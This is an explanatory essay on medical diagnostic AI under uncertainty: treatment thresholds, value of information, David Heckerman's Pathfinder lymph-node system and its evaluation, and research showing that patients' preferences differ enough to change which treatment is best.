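# Should medical AI make diagnoses under uncertainty, and who should own the final decision?

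## How does a diagnosis differ from a probability?

Medical diagnosis means working out which disease explains a patient's symptoms, examination findings and test results. These often fit several diseases, so clinicians keep a differential diagnosis, which is a list of the possible diseases, ideally with a probability for each. Researchers have written programs to help with this since about 1960. Newer programs use large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text, and can work from an ordinary written description of the case.

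Medical AI raises two questions. The first is whether a system should make a diagnosis under uncertainty, that is, name one disease as the patient's condition while others remain possible. The second is who should own the final decision, meaning who makes the choice, answers for it and pays compensation if it causes harm.

Whether medical AI should make diagnoses and who should own the final decision both depend on how a diagnosis differs from a probability. A 52% probability of acid reflux sums up the evidence, and its accuracy doesn't depend on what the patient wants. A diagnosis commits someone to proceed as though the patient has one particular condition. For this reason, Heckerman (1991), in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, classed diagnosis under uncertainty as a decision and barred Pathfinder, his program for lymph-node disease, from making it. *Rational decision making in medicine*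 draws the same distinction for treatment, where evidence comes in degrees but a clinician eventually either acts or does not.

### Three kinds of output

A diagnostic system can give its user probabilities for different diseases, a recommended next test, or a named diagnosis. Many systems give more than one, which makes these outputs easy to confuse.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system that produces probabilities, a choice of tests, and a diagnosis. One language model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor lists the three likeliest diseases and updates their probabilities after every finding, and another picks up to three tests per round that would best distinguish the leading candidates. The panel then asks a question, orders tests, or commits to a diagnosis if its certainty has passed a threshold. The researchers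 tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using a separate model that held the case file and released findings only on request. In one configuration, the system named the right disease in 79.9% of cases at an estimated $2,397 per case, compared with 20% and $2,963 for practising physicians.

Those scores cover the named diagnosis and the bill. They don't cover the probabilities leading up to the diagnosis or show how sure the panel should be before committing to one. That depends on how bad a mistake would be, which can't be judged without specifying for whom.

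A model can be good at naming the final diagnosis but poor at drawing up the differential, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested 21 language models on clinical cases, stage by stage (HealthDay, 2026). According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that ran the study, all of the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given the whole case, but all did poorly at the differential. The tests ran from January to December 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, so the gap may well be smaller in current models.

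Whether a language model gives a diagnosis sometimes depends on one line of its instructions. *Value of Information* (2026) compares two ways of using a model as a diagnostician. In one, the model generates five yes/no questions, each meant to cut the set of possible conditions roughly in half. In the other, the model is told to "Provide a final diagnosis, even if uncertain", with a confidence score from 1 to 100, so it gives a diagnosis whatever the evidence.

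### What a label leaves out

Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, show the damage with a hypothetical patient who comes to an emergency department with chest discomfort. The second column below gives a system's probability for each condition, and the third gives the risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days among patients who actually have that condition. All figures are illustrative.

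| Cause | Probability | 30-day risk if present | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | 0.52 | 0.001 | 0.00052 |
| Muscle or joint pain | 0.18 | 0.001 | 0.00018 |
| Acute coronary syndrome (including heart attack) | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.02700 |
| Pulmonary embolism (clot in the lung) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.00800 |
| Aortic dissection (tear in the main artery) | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.02000 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.05570 |

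The patient's own risk is the sum of the last column:

0.00052 + 0.00018 + 0.02700 + 0.00800 + 0.02000 = 0.05570

The patient's risk of dying or having a cardiac arrest within the month is therefore 5.57%. If the system passes on only its top label, and the next person or program treats "reflux" as a fact, the risk appears to be 0.1%, which is more than fifty times too low. Out of 1,000 patients with this output, about 56 would die or have a cardiac arrest within the month, and 20 of those would have an aortic dissection, the least likely diagnosis on the list. Reflux is still the best single guess, and a system judged only on how often its top label is correct would be scored as fully correct whenever the patient had reflux.

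Humpherys and Jones distinguish two mistakes here. Reporting only the label leaves out the other 48% of the probability. Looking up the risk for "reflux" then applies a figure from patients who have reflux to a patient who only probably has it. Adding a confidence score to the label doesn't fix this. In another of their examples, two patients have the same leading diagnosis with the same 70% confidence. The remaining 30% is the probability of a nearly harmless condition for one patient and a deadly one for the other, so their overall risks are 1.3% and 27.7%.

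The sum is reliable only if the probabilities are correct and the risk within each disease is the same for this patient as for the average patient who has it. A frail 85-year-old with a pulmonary embolism would not meet the second condition. Even a correct 5.57% measures only how much danger the patient is in, so it doesn't determine whether a scan, a drug or a night in hospital is worth having.

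### Utility and the treatment threshold

Decision theory adds utility, a number for how good or bad an outcome is to a particular person. Heckerman describes the standard way to measure it. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. The person compares each outcome in between with a gamble that yields the best outcome with some probability and the worst otherwise. The probability at which the person has no preference between the two is that outcome's utility.

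The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose choices satisfy a few consistency rules, such as not preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, must choose as if maximising expected utility. This is a claim about how people should choose, and psychologists have repeatedly shown that people often choose otherwise.

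In Heckerman's clinical example, a pathologist must distinguish Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, from mononucleosis, which is benign but can look similar under the microscope. If the pathologist reports mononucleosis and the patient has Hodgkin's, the cancer goes untreated and the chance of death rises. If the pathologist reports Hodgkin's and the patient has mononucleosis, the patient needlessly goes through expensive, painful and debilitating treatment. There is no reason to expect these two errors to be equally bad.

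How probable must the disease be before treating is the better choice? Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, brought this question into clinical medicine, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the model. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease. There are two actions, each with two possible outcomes, so there are four utilities:

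Expected utility of treating = *p* × U(treated, sick) + (1 − *p*) × U(treated, healthy)

Expected utility of not treating = *p* × U(untreated, sick) + (1 − *p*) × U(untreated, healthy)

"Healthy" here just means free of the disease in question. Now let *B* be the benefit of treating a sick patient, U(treated, sick) − U(untreated, sick). Let *H* be the harm of treating a healthy one, U(untreated, healthy) − U(treated, healthy). Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

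*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *H*

Treatment is the better choice when this is above zero. Setting it equal to zero and solving for *p* gives the treatment threshold:

*p*\* = *H* / (*H* + *B*)

In this formula, the threshold depends only on the harm and the benefit, so the accuracy of the test or software doesn't affect it. Better evidence changes *p* instead.

Two hypothetical patients each have a 0.15 probability of Hodgkin's disease and a 0.85 probability of mononucleosis. No further test is available, and treatment would add 0.70 to the chance of cure if the disease is Hodgkin's, so *B* = 0.70 for both. They differ in how much harm they assign to treatment that turns out to be needless. Patient A puts it at 0.05 on the gamble scale, meaning that A would accept up to a 5% risk of the worst outcome to avoid such treatment. Patient B, who perhaps dreads infertility or months of sickness far more,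 puts it at 0.30.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of Hodgkin's disease | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Benefit of treatment if sick (*B*) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Harm of treatment if healthy (*H*) | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Threshold *H* / (*H* + *B*) | 0.067 | 0.30 |
| Net expected utility of treating | +0.0625 | −0.15 |
| Better choice | Treat | Do not treat |

Patients A and B have the same biopsy and the same probability of Hodgkin's, but the right action differs. Suppose a system has to report one disease. If it reports mononucleosis, which is much more likely, and the clinician acts on that, patient A misses a worthwhile treatment. Reporting Hodgkin's instead would put patient B through a treatment that B had good reason to refuse. The example understates the problem with reporting a single disease, because it ignores the burden of treatment on patients who do have Hodgkin's. Subtracting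 *H* from the benefit to account for that burden would push the two thresholds further apart, to about 0.07 and 0.43.

There is an 85% chance that Patient A never had cancer, so the treatment will probably turn out to have been unnecessary. Choosing it is still a good decision because it fits what A knew and wanted. Heckerman distinguishes good decisions from good outcomes for cases like this, and the distinction matters later for assigning blame.

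Thresholds also vary widely in practice. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, discuss ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and so helps a surgeon choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. The usual threshold is 10%, which means accepting up to nine extensive operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. When the researchers asked clinicians in different countries, the defensible thresholds ranged from 5%, which allows up to 19 extensive operations on benign tumours per malignant one, to 40%, which allows up to 1.5. A woman with a 20% risk would get extensive surgery under some of these thresholds and conservative surgery under others. Quintana, Schmid and colleagues (2025) derive the same threshold from four utilities in *Evaluating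 clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models*, and add that patients and clinicians can differ on this too.

If a system always names the likelier of two diseases and doctors treat the disease it names, the treatment threshold is 50%. That threshold is correct only when *H* equals *B*. Anyone who judges the system by its accuracy makes the same assumption. According to *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published version of the Van Calster paper, every measure that counts correct classifications is improper at clinically relevant thresholds other than 50% or the true prevalence of the disease. A measure is improper if a model with the wrong probabilities can outscore one with the right ones.

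Djulbegovic and colleagues concede that clinicians have not used the threshold model widely, partly because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones they act on. They also show that the model double-counts when the disease is defined by the event that treatment should prevent, as with a recurrent blood clot, and they derive a different threshold for those cases. Neither problem affects the comparison between patients A and B, where a pathologist could in principle establish the disease without waiting to see what happens to the patient.

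### Calibration and the value of information

Comparing *p* with a threshold makes sense only if *p* is calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events given 70%, for example, should happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is different from the ability to rank patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the model's ranking score, but using those probabilities would steer even women at extreme risk away from the bigger operation. Calibration alone isn't enough either. A program that gave every patient the average rate of the disease would be perfectly calibrated but would not show which patients were more likely to have it.

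Listing probabilities explicitly doesn't make them accurate. Collins, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Model Synthesis Architectures*, had a language model write small probability programs for four invented versions of a chest-pain case, then ran the programs to get a probability-weighted differential diagnosis. A physician on the team found the results generally sensible but thought the probability of a heart attack was much too high in two of the four. Measuring calibration would require many patients with known outcomes, but this example shows how a system could lay out its reasoning in full and still wrongly place a patient above a treatment threshold.

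Patients A and B had no further test available, but usually there is one. The value of information is how much a test's result is expected to improve the decision, before subtracting the test's own cost and harm. If no possible result would change what the patient and clinician do, the value is zero. No test can be worth more than knowing the answer for certain. Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for cases where a test is available. Below the lower one it is best to do nothing, above the upper one it is best to treat immediately, and between them it is best to test. Because the value of a result depends on the decision it would change, patients A and B may value the same test differently.

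### What it means to own a decision

Ownership of a decision consists of the authority to choose, the duty to answer for the choice, and legal liability for harm. Different parties can hold each of these. In an ordinary consultation, a patient might choose, the physician might have to explain the advice, and a hospital might pay damages if the advice was negligent.

The treatment threshold depends on the values assigned to harm (*H*) and benefit (*B*), so authority to choose includes authority over those values, which can come from someone other than the patient. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* uses the same formula but includes the price of treatment in both the benefit and the harm, along with a willingness to pay for each year of healthy life. That willingness to pay could be set by a patient, an insurer or a health ministry, and whoever sets it changes the threshold.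 An engineer also changes the threshold by setting how certain a system must be before it stops asking questions and names a disease.

Humpherys and Jones suppose that their chest-pain patient's physician requests a CT scan to rule out the dangerous causes, and that the insurer pays if the 30-day risk is at least 2%. On the full differential the risk is 5.57%, and the insurer approves the scan. If the request carries only the code for reflux, an automated rule applies the 0.1% figure and the insurer refuses. Listing only the dangerous causes would inflate the risk to about 18%. The choice of which diagnoses to list can therefore decide whether the scan goes ahead, and the party making that choice does not bear the clinical consequences, which Humpherys and Jones call a form of moral hazard. The physician may still have to explain the refusal to the patient, who bears the risk of an undiagnosed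 dissection.

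## Why was Pathfinder not allowed to diagnose under uncertainty?

A team at Stanford University and the University of Southern California began work in 1983 on Pathfinder, a program to help pathologists identify diseases of the lymph nodes. Heckerman, then studying both medicine and AI, worked on the decision theory, and the pathologist Bharat Nathwani supplied most of the medical knowledge. Pathfinder could work out which disease was best to report, however uncertain the evidence. Heckerman did not let it do so, because the best report depended on the patient's values and Pathfinder contained only one set of values, which had not come from the patient.

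### How Pathfinder worked

When a doctor suspects a disease of the lymph nodes, a pathologist examines a sample under the microscope and names the disease, which the doctor then treats. General pathologists, who examine tissue from every part of the body, find lymph nodes especially hard to diagnose. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) cites a study of almost 9,000 malignant lymphomas in which, for certain diseases, specialists had to change the general pathologists' diagnoses in as many as 65% of cases.

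A pathologist can make a wrong diagnosis by missing or misreading a feature of the tissue, or by seeing the features correctly but combining them badly. Pathfinder mainly addressed the second problem. It covered more than 60 diseases, 25 of them benign and the rest cancers. It used about 100 features visible under the microscope, along with some 30 clinical and laboratory findings.

The pathologist entered a finding, and Pathfinder recalculated the probability of every disease. The pathologist could then enter another finding or ask which feature to look at next. In a sample session in Heckerman's book, the user reports that follicles, which are round clusters of immune cells, fill more than 90% of the tissue, lie back to back and have a marked polarity. Pathfinder recommends looking for monocytoid cells, and the user finds them prominent. Only one disease still fits, the early phase of AIDS.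 Pathfinder could report that diagnosis because no uncertainty was left. But Heckerman calls the session atypical, because more than one disease usually remains at the end.

The probabilities came mostly from Nathwani's judgement. The last version needed about 14,000 of them, some as small as one in a million, and measuring them all by experiment would have taken too much time and money. Using probability was also unusual. In *Heckerthoughts*, Heckerman (2023) recalls people in Stanford's AI programme telling him very clearly that probability was not a good measure of uncertainty. The team tried two other methods first, then switched the program to probabilities without telling Nathwani. After a few cases, he exclaimed that its diagnoses had improved a great deal.

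### Choosing the next feature

Pathfinder recommended the feature whose value of information most exceeded its cost. Heckerman and colleagues describe the calculation, which has four steps:

1. Find the diagnosis with the highest expected utility on the present findings.
2. For each result that a new feature might show, update the probabilities and find the best diagnosis again.
3. Work out how much expected utility the new diagnosis gains over the old one, and average this gain over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
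4. Subtract the cost of observing the feature, including money, delay and tedium.

If no feature had a value above its cost, the program suggested that the user stop and make a diagnosis.

Suppose patients A and B each have a 10% probability of Hodgkin's disease and a 90% probability of mononucleosis. Their utilities are the same as before, with a benefit of 0.70 for both and a harm of 0.05 for A and 0.30 for B. The probability of Hodgkin's is above A's treatment threshold but below B's, so the best report is Hodgkin's for A and mononucleosis for B.

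Suppose a feature appears in 80% of Hodgkin's cases and 10% of mononucleosis cases. If the pathologist finds it, the probability of Hodgkin's rises to 47%; otherwise it falls to 2.4%.

For A, finding the feature changes nothing, because the report was already Hodgkin's. Its absence would switch the report to mononucleosis. There is a 0.81 chance that this spares A needless treatment and a 0.02 chance that it misses a cancer:

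Value for A = 0.81 × 0.05 − 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.0265

For B, only finding the feature would change the report. There is a 0.08 chance that this leads to treatment of a real cancer and a 0.09 chance that it leads to needless treatment:

Value for B = 0.08 × 0.70 − 0.09 × 0.30 = 0.0290

Another look at a slide costs almost nothing, so Pathfinder would recommend this feature for both patients and assign it almost the same value, even though the two should get different diagnoses. The two values would differ more with other numbers, but the example shows how a patient's preferences could affect the advice about which feature to examine next less than they affect the diagnosis.

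The calculation evaluates only one feature ahead, so it can miss two features that are useful only together. An earlier program for congenital heart disease lost little accuracy with the same shortcut. The Pathfinder team had not tested how the shortcut affected their own program's accuracy, though the program's questions nearly always impressed Nathwani.

Each time Pathfinder calculated which feature to recommend, it first had to choose a diagnosis under uncertainty internally, so it needed utilities even for that recommendation. Heckerman's rule against such choices applied only to what the program showed its user.

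### How the team measured utilities

The utility model assigned a number to each pairing of the disease a patient has with the disease the pathologist reports. The number covered length of life, pain, distress to the patient and family, and the money lost to treatment and disability. If the pathologist reports cat-scratch disease, which antibiotics cure, in a patient with a viral infection, the only real consequence is a few weeks of unnecessary antibiotics. But reporting a harmless infection in a patient with Hodgkin's disease is often fatal. Heckerman puts the chance of cure at 90% with immediate treatment and less than 20% if treatment waits until the major symptoms appear.

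The model needed one unit for both kinds of mistake, because a decision may have to weigh a likely small harm against an unlikely but very large one. For example, a patient with a one-in-a-thousand chance of syphilis may sensibly prefer to take antibiotics. The model used the micromort, a unit from the Stanford decision analyst Ronald Howard that equals a one-in-a-million chance of death.

Earlier attempts to put minor and major harms on one scale had led to absurd conclusions. Suppose someone would accept a one-in-10,000 chance of death for $1,000. If the price rose in proportion to the risk, the same person would agree to be killed for $10 million. In Howard's model, the price is proportional to the risk only when the risk is small, typically below one in a thousand, and above some larger risk the person would not accept any amount of money.

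The team asked Nathwani what he would pay to avoid various chances of death. His answers implied a price of $20 per micromort, or $20 million for a whole life if the proportion held that far. They then measured the outcomes in two ways:

- For minor outcomes, they asked what he would pay to avoid them. If he would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics, then the antibiotics are as bad as 5 micromorts. On a scale where good health is 1 and immediate, painless death is 0, that outcome has a utility of 0.999995.
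- For major outcomes, such as having Hodgkin's disease and a wrong report of mononucleosis, they used the usual gamble between the best and worst outcomes. It took the form of a magic pill that would either cure him completely or kill him at once without pain.

Sixty diseases make 60 × 60 = 3,600 pairs. Nathwani sorted the diseases into 36 groups with the same treatment and outlook, which left 36 × 36 = 1,296 pairs. The team then split many of the utilities into recurring parts, such as the harm of delaying the right treatment or of taking a treatment for a disease one doesn't have. This removed more than 80% of the remaining questions, leaving fewer than 260. The work still took about 60 hours. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) reports that the newest version's entire probability model took about 85 hours.

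Heckerman describes the result as the preferences of a typical patient, but every number in it came from Nathwani. Heckerman chose him because he understood the consequences of right and wrong diagnoses and because the two already worked well together. An expert's preferences differ from a patient's in some predictable ways. Experts like to distinguish diseases that have identical treatments, because this helps research and so benefits future patients. They are also embarrassed by mistakes and worry about being sued. Heckerman asked Nathwani to ignore these motives and imagine that he had each disease himself. That may have removed the professional motives, but the numbers still reflected one pathologist's attitudes to pain, infertility and death rather than a typical patient's. The team did not report checking them against any patient's attitudes.

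Even one person's value for a life could change. In Heckerman's 1988 paper *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, the expert's answers implied a value of $10 million, half the later figure. At that value, $100 worth of antibiotics is as bad as 10 micromorts instead of 5. In his 1991 book, Heckerman does not explain the change.

### The argument for the ban

Heckerman makes his case in a few sentences, and Heckerman and colleagues give a fuller version. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

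1. When several diseases remain possible, reporting one of them is a decision, and the best decision depends on someone's utilities as well as on the probabilities.
2. The utilities should be the patient's.
3. Patients' preferences differ, sometimes dramatically.
4. The diagnosis that Pathfinder would recommend is somewhat sensitive to the utilities in its model.
5. Measuring every patient's utilities would take far too much time and money.
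6. The features that Pathfinder recommends observing are not sensitive to the utilities.
7. Pathfinder may therefore recommend features using one person's utilities, but it should not recommend a diagnosis while more than one disease remains possible.

The second premise is a moral claim about who should decide. Heckerman and colleagues regard the pathologist as "only a provider of information". In their example, a biopsy leaves a 90% probability of mononucleosis and a 10% probability of Hodgkin's disease. The patient can wait for clearer signs or start treatment for Hodgkin's now, which means chemotherapy and radiotherapy, probable sterility and a higher risk of other cancers. A pathologist who reports "mononucleosis" has in effect chosen to wait, without knowing how this patient feels about either option.

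The third premise is about patients, and other researchers have since studied it in detail. The fourth and sixth are about how Pathfinder behaved, and there is little evidence for them. Heckerman's book says only that he had observed both. The 1992 paper adds that switching from utilities suited to one patient to those suited to another can significantly change the recommended diagnosis. It doesn't say in how many cases the diagnosis changed, or how much the utilities had to change. No such figures seem to have been published.

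Heckerman and colleagues did at least make a comparison for the sixth premise, in what they call an informal study. They built a second version of Pathfinder with a very crude utility model, in which a report scored 1 if it correctly classified the disease as benign or malignant and 0 if it didn't. The two versions often recommended similar features.

This is better evidence than it may look. The crude model treats a missed cancer as exactly as bad as a false report of cancer, and it gives no weight to any other mistake. Few people share those values, and Nathwani probably doesn't either. If two such different models often lead to the same next question, the choice of question can't depend very closely on utilities. But the paper's only measure of agreement is the word "often", and neither model used a real patient's answers. Observing most of the features also involved little pain, risk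 or expense, so the result may not extend to tests that involve more.

Heckerman and colleagues suggest a possible reason for the difference. A diagnosis depends only on the probabilities and the utilities. The choice of feature also depends on how informative the feature is and what it costs, so the utilities may influence that choice less.

Others at Stanford were also thinking about the problem. Heckerman refers readers to a 1990 technical report by Ross Shachter and Mike Hendrickson, *A decision-theoretic perspective on clinicopathologic diagnosis*, for another discussion. He doesn't summarise it, so the reference adds no evidence about how sensitive Pathfinder's diagnoses were.

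### What Heckerman hoped the ban would do

Even if the program can't name a disease, the pathologist still has to send a report. If the report names one disease, the pathologist has made the choice the program was barred from making, probably also without knowing the patient's values. The ban protects the patient only if someone who can weigh the uncertainty with the patient is told about it.

Heckerman saw this and meant the ban to change how doctors communicate. In the short term, he hoped pathologists would start stating their uncertainty as probabilities. In the example above, the report would put mononucleosis at 90% and Hodgkin's disease at 10%, and the treating doctor would know there was a decision to make.

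His long-term hope was much more ambitious. Everyone involved in a patient's care, including the primary physician, pathologist, radiologist, surgeon, oncologist, radiotherapist and patient, would use decision theory to work out the best treatment together. An expanded version of Pathfinder could give them a shared decision model. Presumably, the pathologist would supply the probabilities, the oncologist the effects of treatment, and the patient the utilities. The fifth premise would then be a practical obstacle that better tools might remove, and a program that held the patient's own utilities could recommend a diagnosis without contradicting the argument.

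### The 53-case evaluation

The ban was not a response to poor performance. Heckerman and Nathwani tested two versions of the program, which the book calls Pathfinder III and Pathfinder IV. Pathfinder III assumed that, for a given disease, every feature was independent of the others. This is often false. In certain diseases, for example, abundant follicles make it much more likely that nearby channels in the node have been destroyed. Pathfinder IV represented such connections.

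They took the first 53 usable cases from a library of cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. These cases were probably harder than average. A community pathologist who had recently trained with him examined the slides and entered the features she saw into both versions.

Heckerman and Nathwani then needed a gold standard, meaning a correct answer to compare the two versions of the program with. They rejected the obvious choice, the disease each patient turned out to have, because of how pathologists observe. Experts tend to recognise the disease at once and then list mostly the features that confirm it, so both versions do well on an expert's list. Non-specialists misread or miss some features, and an earlier study had found that these errors were large enough to hide any difference between the two versions.

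They used Nathwani's judgement instead. He looked only at the list of features that the other pathologist had entered, and gave his own probability for each disease. The comparison then had three steps:

1. Find the best diagnosis under Pathfinder's probabilities, and the best diagnosis under Nathwani's, using the same utilities for both.
2. Calculate the expected utility of each diagnosis, treating Nathwani's probabilities as correct.
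3. Subtract the first expected utility from the second. The difference is the loss from relying on Pathfinder.

If both sets of probabilities led to the same diagnosis, the loss was zero. So for the test, the researchers had the program name one disease while others remained possible, which Heckerman did not allow it to do for users.

| | Pathfinder III | Pathfinder IV |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating by Nathwani (0–10) | 7.99 | 8.94 |
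| Same diagnosis as the gold standard | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Mean loss per case (micromorts) | 340 | 16 |
| Standard deviation of loss (micromorts) | 1,684 | 104 |

The ratings in the first row came from a separate exercise, in which Nathwani scored each set of probabilities without knowing which version had produced it. A gap of about one point out of ten is hard to interpret, but the losses are easier to value. At Nathwani's price of $20 per micromort, the reduction in losses was worth about $6,000 per case to a patient. The newer version had taken about 40 more hours to build, which the researchers valued at $400 an hour. That extra work would pay for itself after three cases, or after seven if the 60 hours spent on the utility model are included.

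All of the loss came from the few cases where the diagnoses differed. It averaged about 3,000 micromorts, or a 0.3% chance of death, for each of Pathfinder III's six mismatches, and about 280 micromorts for each of Pathfinder IV's three. These averages are unstable because they depend on so few cases. By the researchers' test, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

Heckerman and Nathwani also conclude that Pathfinder IV is at least as accurate as Nathwani, but their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They point out that their design could never show the program beating him, since his answers were the standard. They report that if the two were equally good, a loss of 16 micromorts or more would arise by chance 12.5% of the time. But with only three non-zero losses, a test that shuffles the results between the program and the expert will give roughly that figure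 however large the losses are, so it could not have detected a serious shortfall. The evaluation does show that the program usually reached the diagnosis that Nathwani's own probabilities implied, which is impressive for a program covering more than 60 diseases.

### Why accuracy does not answer the objection

Nathwani supplied the program's probabilities, its utilities and the gold standard. This was a practical way to compare two versions of the same program, but a perfect score would show only that Pathfinder chose what Nathwani would have chosen if he were the patient.

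The same error in a probability can cause a loss for one patient and none for another. Suppose Pathfinder gives Hodgkin's disease a probability of 5% when the gold standard is 10%. Patient A's threshold for reporting Hodgkin's is 6.7%, so Pathfinder's figure leads to a report of mononucleosis, while the gold standard leads to a report of Hodgkin's. The loss is 0.10 × 0.70 − 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.025. Patient B's threshold is 30%, so both figures lead to a report of mononucleosis and the loss is zero.

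Heckerman and Nathwani acknowledge that the losses they report are meaningful to a particular patient only to the extent that the patient's utilities match the ones in the model. More cases, better slides or a better gold standard would have made the probabilities more trustworthy, but the utilities would still have been Nathwani's. If the fourth premise is right, even a program with perfect probabilities would sometimes recommend the wrong diagnosis for a patient whose utilities differed from his.

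One could reply that general pathologists were already making this choice for patients, with worse probabilities and no explicit utilities. A program using Nathwani's probabilities and utilities might have saved lives, even if it sometimes chose wrongly for people with unusual preferences. The evaluation doesn't show whether it would have, because it didn't compare Pathfinder's diagnoses with those of unaided general pathologists and assumed that pathologists using the program would always accept its diagnosis.

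### What became of Pathfinder

Pathfinder was already on sale by then. The team had rebuilt it for MS-DOS computers under the name Intellipath, and the American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling it in North America in 1988. It came with reference texts, an automatic report generator, and a videodisc of microscope images where users unsure what a feature looked like could see typical and unusual examples. Heckerman and colleagues call it a commercial success. By 1992 about 200 pathologists were using it, some for training, and the team had built similar systems for other tissues, including breast, bone, skin and stomach.

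The team had also combined the newest version of Pathfinder with the videodisc, and planned clinical trials funded by the National Cancer Institute. The trials were to compare pathologists with and without the program, and to find out whether pathologists can tell when they need help. They would have tested the program as an aid to a pathologist who still made the diagnosis. The larger version of Pathfinder, in which doctors and patient would share one decision model, was only a hope.

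## Do patients' preferences differ enough to change the decision?

Heckerman's case against diagnosing under uncertainty depends on patients' preferences differing, sometimes dramatically. The differences must be large enough to change which option is best. The invented patients A and B differed that much, but real patients might not. If nearly everyone with a 15% chance of Hodgkin's disease would choose the same treatment, a program could use one set of utilities for all of them and rarely recommend the wrong treatment.

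Researchers have studied this since the 1970s, mostly by asking people how much survival they would give up for something else they value.

### How much survival people would trade

Patients with lung cancer may be more likely to live five years with surgery than with radiotherapy, but some die from the operation. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer and found them quite averse to any risk of immediate death. After combining these attitudes with survival figures, they concluded that radiotherapy would be the better choice for several patients.

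Suppose that 10 of every 100 people who have surgery die within weeks and 35 are alive after five years. With radiotherapy, nobody dies in those first weeks, but only 25 are alive after five years. A patient who mostly wants to be there for a grandchild's birth in the spring has a good reason to choose radiotherapy, even though surgery offers a better chance of living five years.

*Patients' Preferences for Surgical Management of Esophageal Cancer* reports that 97 patients would, on average, give up 3.9 percentage points of five-year survival for an operation with a 2.5-point lower risk of death in hospital. The confidence interval for the 3.9-point figure runs from 0.6 to 7.3, so the patients may have weighed early and late deaths equally, although the average suggests a special dread of dying early. The average also doesn't show how many patients would have chosen differently from the rest.

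Cancer of the larynx, or voice box, poses a starker choice, because the operation that offers better survival takes away normal speech. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) asked 37 healthy volunteers, all firefighters or business executives, how they valued a longer life and a normal voice, then used expected utility to work out the better treatment for each. Radiotherapy was better for about 20% of them, or only about seven people. Wise, Fried and colleagues, in *Speech and Survival*, objected that none of the volunteers had the disease. But *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life* reports that 20% of actual patients would accept a shorter life to keep their voice or their earlier quality of life.

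Laccourreye, Malinvaud and colleagues (2012), in *Trade-Off Between Survival and Laryngeal Preservation in Advanced Laryngeal Cancer*, found many more people willing to trade. They gave an anonymous questionnaire to 309 people attending an ear, nose and throat clinic in France:

- 24.6% put survival first and would not consider any trade.
- 62.5% would accept a lower chance of cure to keep the larynx. The reduction they would accept ranged from 5% to 100%, with a mean of 33%.
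- 12.9% could not decide.

If keeping the larynx lowered the chance of cure by four percentage points, 62.5% of these people would keep it and 24.6% would have it removed for the same tumour. The share willing to make this trade depends on how much survival is at stake, which may be why it was so much lower in the earlier studies. Among those who could decide, none of the characteristics the researchers analysed, including age and education, predicted the choice, so a doctor could not have worked it out from the patient's file.

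Preferences differed most in interviews with lung-cancer patients who had already had chemotherapy and so knew what it was like. Several would accept it for as little as one extra week of life, while others would refuse it even for an extra 24 months.

Early prostate cancer leaves room for patients' preferences because survival differs so little between treatments. The British ProtecT trial randomly assigned 1,643 men to active monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues reported in 2023 that after 15 years, 3.1% of the men assigned to monitoring had died of the cancer, compared with 2.2% of those assigned to surgery and 2.9% of those assigned to radiotherapy. The cancer had spread in 9.4% of the monitoring group and about 5% of each of the other groups. But between 7 and 12 years after joining the trial, 18% to 24% of the men assigned to surgery needed pads for leaking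 urine, about twice the share in the monitoring group. A man who fears the cancer spreading could reasonably choose differently from one who fears incontinence, although ProtecT didn't measure how many men have each fear.

All of these studies are about treatment for a known disease. When the diagnosis is uncertain, the same attitudes determine the treatment threshold, which is how probable a disease must be before a person would act on it. People who disagree this much about treatment will therefore often have different thresholds.

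### What doctors think their patients want

Differences in patients' preferences would matter less if doctors could guess them, but Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012) argue that doctors guess badly and rarely find out that they were wrong. Their paper, *Patients' Preferences Matter*, uses the term "preference diagnosis" for a doctor's inference about what a fully informed patient would choose, and treats a mistaken one as a kind of misdiagnosis.

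Their example is Susan, who is 78 and has heart failure and breast cancer. She has a mastectomy on her surgeon's advice, and the pathologist confirms the cancer. She then learns that a friend of the same age chose hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else before the cancer caused any trouble. Susan realises she would have done the same. The medical diagnosis was right and the operation went well, so nobody at the hospital learns that anything went wrong.

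*Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), a shorter article by the same three researchers, reports that doctors believed 71% of breast-cancer patients rated keeping their breast as a top priority, but only 7% of patients did. Doctors also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy rated living as long as possible as a top priority, but only 59% did.

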